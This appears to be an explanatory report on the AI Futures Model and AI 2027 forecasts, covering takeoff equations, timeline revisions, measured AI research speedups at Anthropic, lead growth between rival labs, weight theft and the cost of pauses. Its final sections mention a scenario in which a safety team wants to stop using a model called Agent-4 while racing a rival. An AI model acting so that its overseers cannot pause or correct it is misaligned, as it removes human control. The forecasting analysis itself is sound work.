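The AI Futures Model uses one set of equations for the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence. They form a loop:

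1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the lab can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the lab gains from each experiment. The number of experiments multiplied by their average value is the lab's research effort.
4. Research effort adds to a stock of all the research done so far. A larger stock makes software more efficient, but each further gain requires a bigger addition to the stock.
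5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. With more effective compute, the lab can train AIs that are better at coding and have better taste, which increases research effort.

In the rebuilt model, most of the gains from automation come from coding at first. After an automated coder (AC) arrives, more of the gains come from better research taste, because the lab already has plenty of code and too few chips to test it. Once AIs match the best human researcher's taste, people are no longer needed, and the speed of takeoff depends on how fast the AIs' taste keeps improving.

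For the period after the superhuman coder (SC), the old model used only fixed multipliers and estimates of how long the work would take humans alone, with no such loop. The new model calculates the multiplier from its inputs, so a reader who disagrees with the multiplier has to dispute an input.

The milestones have changed too. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) no longer needs 30 times the speed and numbers of human researchers. It only has to match the output of a lab whose human researchers are all as good as its best one. Predicting an SAR in the new model therefore doesn't mean predicting a 25-fold speedup. The project also added top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a milestone between an SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI). TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

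### Why the superhuman coder moved back five years

With median parameters, the old model's simpler version predicted an SC in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the delay as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the lab's compute and staff | 1 year |
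| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

More than half of the first year came from slower growth than the forecasters expected in the length of task that AIs could complete with 80% reliability. The other changes were mostly corrections to the method. Two of the five years came from the early speedups that titotal had questioned, although the correction for diminishing returns is separate from titotal's point.

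Five years is the largest of several possible estimates of the delay. The old model predicts an SC in September 2028 if time horizons grow exponentially, which makes the delay a little over three years. The forecasters' own views also changed less than the model's predictions. In April 2025 Lifland already expected an SC in 2030, later than the model predicted, and in December Lifland's median for the easier AC milestone was mid-2032. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news articles about the revision contained substantial errors.

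These changes show that the AI 2027 team overestimated how much weaker AIs would speed up research. That is a reason for caution about the team's other multipliers, but none of the changes provides a new estimate to replace the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC).

### The condition for acceleration

After full automation, the outcome depends on how much research taste improves when software becomes more efficient, and on how much more research the lab needs to achieve that gain in efficiency. If taste improves by more than the research requirement grows, each step takes less time than the last. The authors call this a taste-only singularity because it needs no extra chips or further improvement in coding.

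They summarise the race between the two with *b*, the length of one doubling of the multiplier divided by the length of the doubling before it. Below 1, progress accelerates. The model's formula can be written as:

b = 2^(cost/taste − 1)

Here research taste grows as software efficiency raised to the power "taste", and the required stock of research grows as efficiency raised to the power "cost". In the median case, taste is 0.248 and cost is 0.315. A tenfold gain in efficiency makes each experiment 1.8 times as valuable but requires 2.1 times as much accumulated research, so each tenfold gain takes about 17% longer than the last. The multiplier doubles when efficiency rises about 16-fold, so each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the one before, and *b* is 1.2.

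The old model can be described in the same terms, because *r* is taste divided by cost. The old *r* values of 2.8 and 1.6 give *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78, which the authors round to 0.7. The new median corresponds to an *r* of 0.79, close to the 0.83 that Epoch AI measured for computer chess.

The difference between a *b* of 0.7 and one of 1.2 compounds with each doubling. AI 2027's multiplier rises from 25 to 2,000 after the SAR, or 6.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, all 6.3 take 3 months when *b* is 0.7 and almost 11 months when it is 1.2. Small differences in *b* also affect how a laboratory's lead over a rival changes over time.

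Takeoff need not stall at a *b* of 1.2, because *b* describes the effect of taste alone, and the full model also includes new chips and better coding. For the same *b*, these make takeoff faster in the new model than in the old one, which held compute fixed. *b* also leaves out the limits of intelligence, which would slow the last part of takeoff.

The simulations also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them *b* is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, so AI 2027's rate of acceleration is now an optimistic case that the authors still take seriously. The 17% figure rises to 35% among simulations in which the SC arrives in 2027, as it does in the scenario. Part of that link comes from the authors' assumption that if AIs improve quickly at coding, they probably improve quickly at taste as well. Kokotajlo has doubts about the link, because if coding automation comes late, labs will have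 far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### The judgments that remain

The authors attribute most of the change in *b* to one input, how fast AIs' research taste improves. They had no long record of AI research taste to extrapolate, so they looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures. This is better than the old method of working backwards from a guessed human-only time, but it still assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves like the skills that have been measured.

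The forecasters disagree about this input, which they express as a "taste slope". The AI Futures Project calls it by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only that number to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time between an AC and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised some of these estimates after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AIs' research taste. The table gives a rough value of *b* for each forecaster, assuming that the December figure of 1.2 used Lifland's earlier estimates and that everyone agrees with Lifland about the research cost.

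| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher's taste compared with the median's | Approximate *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | About 4 times | 0.89 |

On these figures, the people who built the model disagree on whether progress accelerates or slows. Even Kokotajlo's value implies weaker acceleration than the 0.7 in AI 2027.

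Other inputs are also guesses. The model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, although Lifland suspects a shortage of good data would delay the AC. The authors call the model's step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else very rough. In December, Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and wanted to think more about delays from steps that must happen in sequence. Kokotajlo also thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any single parameter.

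The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. The December model gave a 26% chance of getting from an AC to ASI within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. It also omits the possibility that a lab with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer chips.

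### The forecasts in 2026

In the year after the rebuild, the forecasts moved back towards AI 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff AI 2027 placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at 70% to 90%.

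The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than either had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He also now thought that an AC would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. The date depended heavily on this judgment, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing a company's programmers.

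To reduce this dependence, the August update added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in spring 2028.

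All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on some of the inputs.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

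The authors then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, an SAR arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of their speedup gives mid-2028. None of these three calculations includes any further acceleration from AI.

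Lifland and colleagues also returned to the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for an SAR among those runs is February 2027. This result deserves less weight than the simpler ones because it relies on the few runs that matched a speedup to which the model had given a very low probability. If the model failed to predict the speedup because its structure is wrong, those runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. The median date is later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

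The table shows how the estimates of takeoff have changed. They don't all start or end at the same milestone.

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | About one year from an SC to ASI |
| December 2025 | Lifland: 30% chance of getting from an AC to ASI within one year, 60% within three years |
| August 2026 | Lifland, on AXRP: median of two years from an AC to superintelligence |
| November 2026 | All the authors: an SAR is likely in 2027, with a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

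The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their dates are close to AI 2027's, but the forecasts don't restore its multipliers. The authors now expect a weaker kind of SAR in 2027. TED-AI only has to match top experts, while AI 2027's ASI far surpasses them.

### Objections to the latest forecast

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought that many people were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months, and that some now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility.

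In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to the step from an SAR to TED-AI. METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long delay mostly think it will come afterwards, when AIs need data from other fields. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, because it concerns the part of the model that the authors consider very rough. It is a weaker objection to an SAR in 2027.

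Tadepalli also argued that growth in experiment compute probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the simulations selected for showing a 1.7-fold speedup from AI labour overstate AI's contribution, and their later multipliers will also be too high.

The time-horizon method has a separate problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as those the companies observed. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied.

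These figures are evidence against dating the AC by time horizons alone, as the December 2025 model did. They are weaker evidence against the November forecast, which starts from the measured pace of progress at Anthropic. An AI that can't finish a long project alone may still speed up research a great deal if people divide the work into shorter tasks. But an SAR would have to work without that help, so a persistent gap between benchmarks and real work would delay it even if today's speedup is as large as the authors think.

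## Checking the multipliers against speedups measured in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work in 2025 and 2026 range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Much of that spread comes from measuring different things. An AI company can measure how much code its staff produce, how much faster each researcher gets work done, how much faster its software improves (the multiplier), or how much faster its models improve overall. A large gain in code output can mean successively smaller gains in the other three.

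### From code to overall progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that this would make a researcher 2.8 times as productive if coding took half of their time before AI and AI doesn't speed up the other half. The estimate uses a standard economic model in which, under these assumptions, each researcher's output grows with the square root of the amount of code.

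This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If only half of Anthropic's code is as useful as the old code, useful output has risen fourfold and researchers are twice as productive.

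Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Greenblatt models software progress as research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. Software accounts for roughly half of AI progress, and the other half continues at its usual pace, so the overall multiplier is the average of 1.8 and 1, or 1.4.

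| Quantity | If all the code is as useful as before | If half of it is |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | 8 times | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| Multiplier | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

### Trials and surveys of individual workers

In the most careful measurement of time saved, a trial in early 2025, METR (2025) randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI by 16 open-source developers. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR also gave some of the tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

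The trial covered early-2025 models in one kind of work, and better models have made it harder to repeat. METR points out that the effort to finish a task without AI keeps growing, which makes trials more expensive. In a second trial in late 2025, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Without those people and tasks, a trial will tend to understate the speedup.

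Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard far faster than by hand, but the dashboard adds little value if the project didn't need one. Value is closer than speed to what the AI 2027 multiplier measures. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

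Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public results from two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

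Greenblatt's estimates for the leading companies were lower than the survey's. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by spring. Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model had made its employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interpreted this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered a gain that large very unlikely.

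### The scenario's early predictions

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 on the pace of algorithmic progress in early 2026. The multiplier rises to 2 by the end of that year with the latest version of its Agent-1 model, to 3 in January 2027 with Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, and to 4 in March with a superhuman coder (SC).

AI 2027's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 was probably too high. In a late-2024 survey of four researchers, the median estimate of the speedup from AI was 1.15. In Greenblatt's model, a multiplier of 1.5 requires researchers to be about 2.1 times as productive. He estimated that AI speeds up research engineering by a factor of 1.4, which would give a multiplier of only 1.2 even if AI sped up the rest of the researchers' work equally.

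Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading broadly agrees, putting progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They based this on averages from 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75%. These figures cover many kinds of prediction, not just research speedups. On the speedups, one of the forecasters wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that AI's contribution in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was in early 2025.

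Part of that error was in the starting point. The authors published the scenario before METR's trial came out, and they now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The forecaster therefore called the grade arguably too harsh, because AI's contribution grew significantly during the year even though its level was lower than predicted. The later multipliers depend more on continued growth than on whether the scenario started from 1.05 or 1.15.

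### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast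 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, but that adding unreleased internal models makes that reading hard to defend.

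METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. A new kind of model could be one such factor, since it can speed up progress without doing any research itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked this to the arrival of reasoning models.

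Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the closest match to AI 2027's multiplier.

A rough conversion to a software speedup is still possible. Four-fifths of a 90% increase is 72%, so AI alone would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software is half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. The table applies the same arithmetic to other estimates.

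| Estimate | Overall pace | Share of the increase due to AI | Overall speedup from AI | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Low end that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| High end that would not surprise METR | 3 | 80% | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Main measurement, with half due to AI | 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.9 |

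The scenario's multiplier for late 2026 is about 2, so Anthropic could be behind or ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7-fold speedup puts Anthropic five months ahead. The conversion in the table gives a shorter lead, because the scenario passes a multiplier of 2.4 by January 2027, at most three months after METR's visit ended.

### Whether researchers are ten times as fast

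In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If AI doubles the overall pace, software must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts the gain needed today at around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

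These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated a 1.6x speedup for research engineering, and in August Kokotajlo thought that AI doubled the speed of software engineers. Either AI's contribution grew several-fold within months, or much of Anthropic's acceleration came from something else. The staff reports only weakly support the larger figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

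More chips for experiments could explain some of the gap. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use a separate share of the chips. Tadepalli calculates that if research compute grew in proportion to AI's contribution, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, for instance, labour would account for 55% of the joint effect, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

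AI 2027's multiplier holds compute nearly fixed, so it would exclude the benefit of those extra chips. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic's multiplier would be below 2, and its researchers would not need to be ten times as fast. However, Tadepalli infers this from what Anthropic had reason to do, and testing it directly would require the company's research compute figures.

### Anthropic's own threshold

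Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Because the threshold concerns overall progress, a doubling would correspond to a multiplier of about 3.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the same report. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section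 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company rather than a new measurement of the multiplier.

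### Which multipliers the evidence can test

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 can test the scenario's multipliers of 1.5, 2 and perhaps 3. The 1.5 for early 2026 looks too high, but the 2 for late 2026 is well within the range METR's assessment allows. The rapid change between those dates favours AI 2027 more than either value does, because few forecasters expected it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

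No one has measured a speedup as large as the forecast's multiplier of 5 for an SC, but converting code to progress gives a rough check. An SC makes coding about 100 times faster. If researchers' output still grew with the square root of the amount of code, they would be 10 times as productive, and applying Greenblatt's exponent would give a multiplier of 3.5. That is near the bottom of the forecast's 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. This estimate leaves out the savings in experiment compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from an SC, but it also extrapolates a rule based on eight times as much code to a hundred times as much.

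Current data can't show whether the optimists or the sceptics are right about the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The table uses the production function from the debate over chips, with equal weights on labour and compute. It compares the case where extra labour always helps (σ = 1) with the manufacturing estimate (σ of about 0.7), under which scarce chips put a low ceiling on the speedup.

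| Gain in research labour | Multiplier if σ is 1 | Multiplier if σ is about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 900 times | 30 | 4.8 |

If AI triples research labour, the multipliers in the two cases differ by less than the error in any existing measurement. Even if AI increases labour tenfold, both multipliers fall within the range implied by METR's figures. They differ widely only at the amounts of labour that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would provide, where one case allows a multiplier of 25 and the other rules it out.

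The measured gains also come from a different kind of help than the multipliers of 25 and above, which depend on AI's research taste. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon.

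*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't tell how far beyond a multiplier of 2 or 3 it applies.

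## Working out how a small lead grows under the multipliers

If a rival follows the leader's path exactly but three months later, the calendar lead stays at three months throughout takeoff, however fast the research goes. The capability gap can still grow, because the leader may achieve far more in the last three months of takeoff than in the first three.

### A rival three months behind

The calendar-time formula gives the rival's position at any moment. With the forecast's medians, the leader goes from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in 0.85 years. By then, a rival three months behind has had 0.60 years since reaching SC. It takes the first 0.40 to reach a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and gets part of the way to a superintelligent one (SIAR) in the other 0.21, which brings its multiplier to about 67.

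| When the leader reaches | Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Ratio | Human-only research the rival needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 25 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 29 | 8.6 | 18 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | 67 | 30 | 106 years |

By the end, the leader does as much research in a week as the rival does in 30 weeks. The rival still has 106 of the 118 years' worth of human-only research left to do, and it finishes this in the next three months.

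These ratios compare speed at AI research. They don't measure how much better the leader would be at hacking, making weapons or running a business.

The gap can also close again. The rival gets ASI three months after the leader, and the leader is then still ahead only if it has kept improving. In AI 2027 the leader does keep improving, and the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into estimating where the multiplier would stop rising, because they thought the story would be basically the same if it stopped at 1,000.

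### When the gap widens and when it narrows

The ratio between the two multipliers can grow or shrink, depending on *b*, the length of each doubling relative to the last. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months. A three-month lead is then worth three-quarters of a doubling, so the leader's multiplier is 1.7 times the rival's. If *b* is 0.7, the second doubling takes 2.8 months and the third takes two, so the same lead is worth more doublings and the ratio grows. The ratio shrinks if *b* is 1.2, because each doubling takes longer and three months cover a smaller fraction of it.

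| *b* | Time for the leader's first six doublings | Ratio after one doubling | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 1.7 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 1 | 24 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 40 months | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In AI 2027, a small lead becomes so large because *b* is about 0.7. At the December 2025 model's median of 1.2, better research taste alone would narrow the gap, but new chips and better coding could still widen it.

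In some of that model's simulations, the intelligence explosion dies down and the lab needs more compute to reach ASI, which the AI Futures Project calls a fizzle. The rival would then catch up while the leader waited for chips.

### What the size of the gap depends on

The next table shows how far behind the rival is when the leader reaches ASI. Except where noted, the lead is three months and the other inputs are the forecast's medians. The rows for *b* apply from the SAR onwards and start with a two-month doubling, the formula's value at that point.

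| What changes | Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 67 | 30 |
| Lead of one week | 2,000 | 1,090 | 1.8 |
| Lead of one month | 2,000 | 430 | 4.6 |
| Lead of six months | 2,000 | 17 | 115 |
| SC multiplier halved | 2,000 | 67 | 30 |
| SAR multiplier halved | 2,000 | 55 | 36 |
| SIAR multiplier halved | 2,000 | 128 | 16 |
| ASI multiplier halved | 1,000 | 107 | 9.4 |
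| All four multipliers halved | 1,000 | 155 | 6.5 |
| All human-only times doubled | 2,000 | 309 | 6.5 |
| All human-only times halved | 2,000 | 17 | 115 |
| *b* of 0.7 | 2,000 | 79 | 25 |
| *b* of 1 | 2,000 | 707 | 2.8 |
| *b* of 1.2 | 2,000 | 1,370 | 1.5 |
| Multiplier stops rising at 1,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 14 |
| Multiplier stops rising at 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |

The SC's multiplier makes no difference here, because the final gap depends only on the leader's progress in its last three months, and the leader passed the SAR long before then. The SAR's multiplier has little effect on the gap by itself, but the two later multipliers depend on it. If halving the SAR's multiplier also halves those two, the rival is at 155 when the leader reaches 1,000.

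Halving the ASI's multiplier cuts the ratio from 30 to 9.4, but much of that drop comes from the leader's lower final multiplier. The rival is between an SAR and a SIAR in both cases.

Halving every multiplier has the same effect on the ratio as doubling every human-only time or halving the lead, since each halves the progress that the lead represents. A slow takeoff therefore makes a short lead much less important. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an automated coder (AC) to superintelligence was two years, but his 80th percentile was about ten. If the whole takeoff took two years, the rival's multiplier would be about 350 when the leader's reached 2,000, and if it took ten years, the rival's would be about 1,030.

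The time humans alone would need for the last stage is the most uncertain input. If it is 2.4 years, the low end of its 80% interval, the rival would be at a multiplier of 30. If it is a million years, the high end, progress would be so slow by then that the two would be practically level.

Once both labs reach a ceiling on the multiplier, they work equally fast, but the rival is still less capable. If the ceiling is 250, the rival remains three months behind, which at that speed is about 62 years of human-only research. With a ceiling of 25, it would be about six years behind. That is much less than 106 years, but systems six years of ordinary AI research apart are still very different. A ceiling of 1,000 moves the rival only from 67 to 72, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that such a ceiling would hardly change their story.

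### Stolen weights and leaked ideas

Real rivals don't follow the same path at a fixed delay. In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The theft of Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, helps cut the delay to two months by August 2027.

In August 2027, DeepCent's multiplier matches OpenBrain's from June, so DeepCent is on the same path, two months behind. The theft has cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, but the capability gap is wider than before. At the 2026 multiplier of 1.5, six months of research equalled about nine months of unaided work. Between June and August 2027, as its multiplier rises from 10 to 25, OpenBrain does nearly three years' worth of unaided work.

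A theft resets the calendar lead. Suppose the rival copies the leader's SAR on the day the leader finishes it and needs a month to get it running. If the rival then follows the leader's path, it is one month behind, whether it was three or nine months behind before the theft. When the leader reaches ASI, the rival's multiplier is 430 rather than 67.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an automated researcher would erase America's lead just when the labs most needed time for safety work. Harjas points out that a security startup broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. The incident makes a determined government's chances of stealing a model look better, but it doesn't show that a rival could already do so, because copying several terabytes of weights unnoticed is harder than taking over accounts.

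A lab can have a model's weights without knowing how to build the next model. The AI Futures Project estimated that stealing OpenBrain's early-2026 model would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, which is that model's multiplier. To keep pace after that, China also needs OpenBrain's new algorithms and enough chips to use them. In August 2027 DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, and by November OpenBrain's calendar lead is back to three months.

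In the scenario, algorithms can leak without anyone stealing a file, because many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation and its employees share houses with people from other AI companies. One spy keeps reporting to Beijing until August and reveals the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

If every important idea leaked within a month, the calendar lead would be roughly a month plus the time the rival needed to implement them. That would still leave a large gap late in takeoff, because a month of research at a multiplier of 250 equals about 21 years of unaided work. Leaks might also become less useful, because a person can describe the idea behind a new training method to a friend but would need access to the company's files to pass on 20 years' worth of findings every month.

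### What a pause costs

If the leader stops all research and the rival doesn't, every month of the pause takes a month off the calendar lead. A wide capability gap doesn't buy any extra time. Suppose the leader pauses at a SIAR, with a multiplier of 250 and a lead of three months:

| Length of the pause | Rival's multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 29 |
| 1 month | 41 |
| 2 months | 71 |
| 3 months | 250 |

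After two months, the leader still looks more than three times as fast, but the rival is one month from catching up. A leader that used the capability gap to judge whether a pause was safe would overestimate how much time it had.

OpenBrain's leaders face this choice in the autumn of 2027, when their safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to write a slowdown ending in which humans had more than two or three months to make the AI safe, but struggled to make it realistic because it required too much geopolitical good luck.

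Slowing one part of the work delays progress much less than stopping all of it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated that delay.

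The estimate is so small because researchers keep improving their algorithms during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but produces a better model. If ASI also arrived two to three days later, a three-month lead would hardly change, and the rival would be at 71 instead of 67 when the leader reached ASI. Stopping all research for six weeks would put the rival at about 290.

Restricting how a company uses its new models has a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day version.

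| Waiting period | Delay to an SAR | Delay to an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

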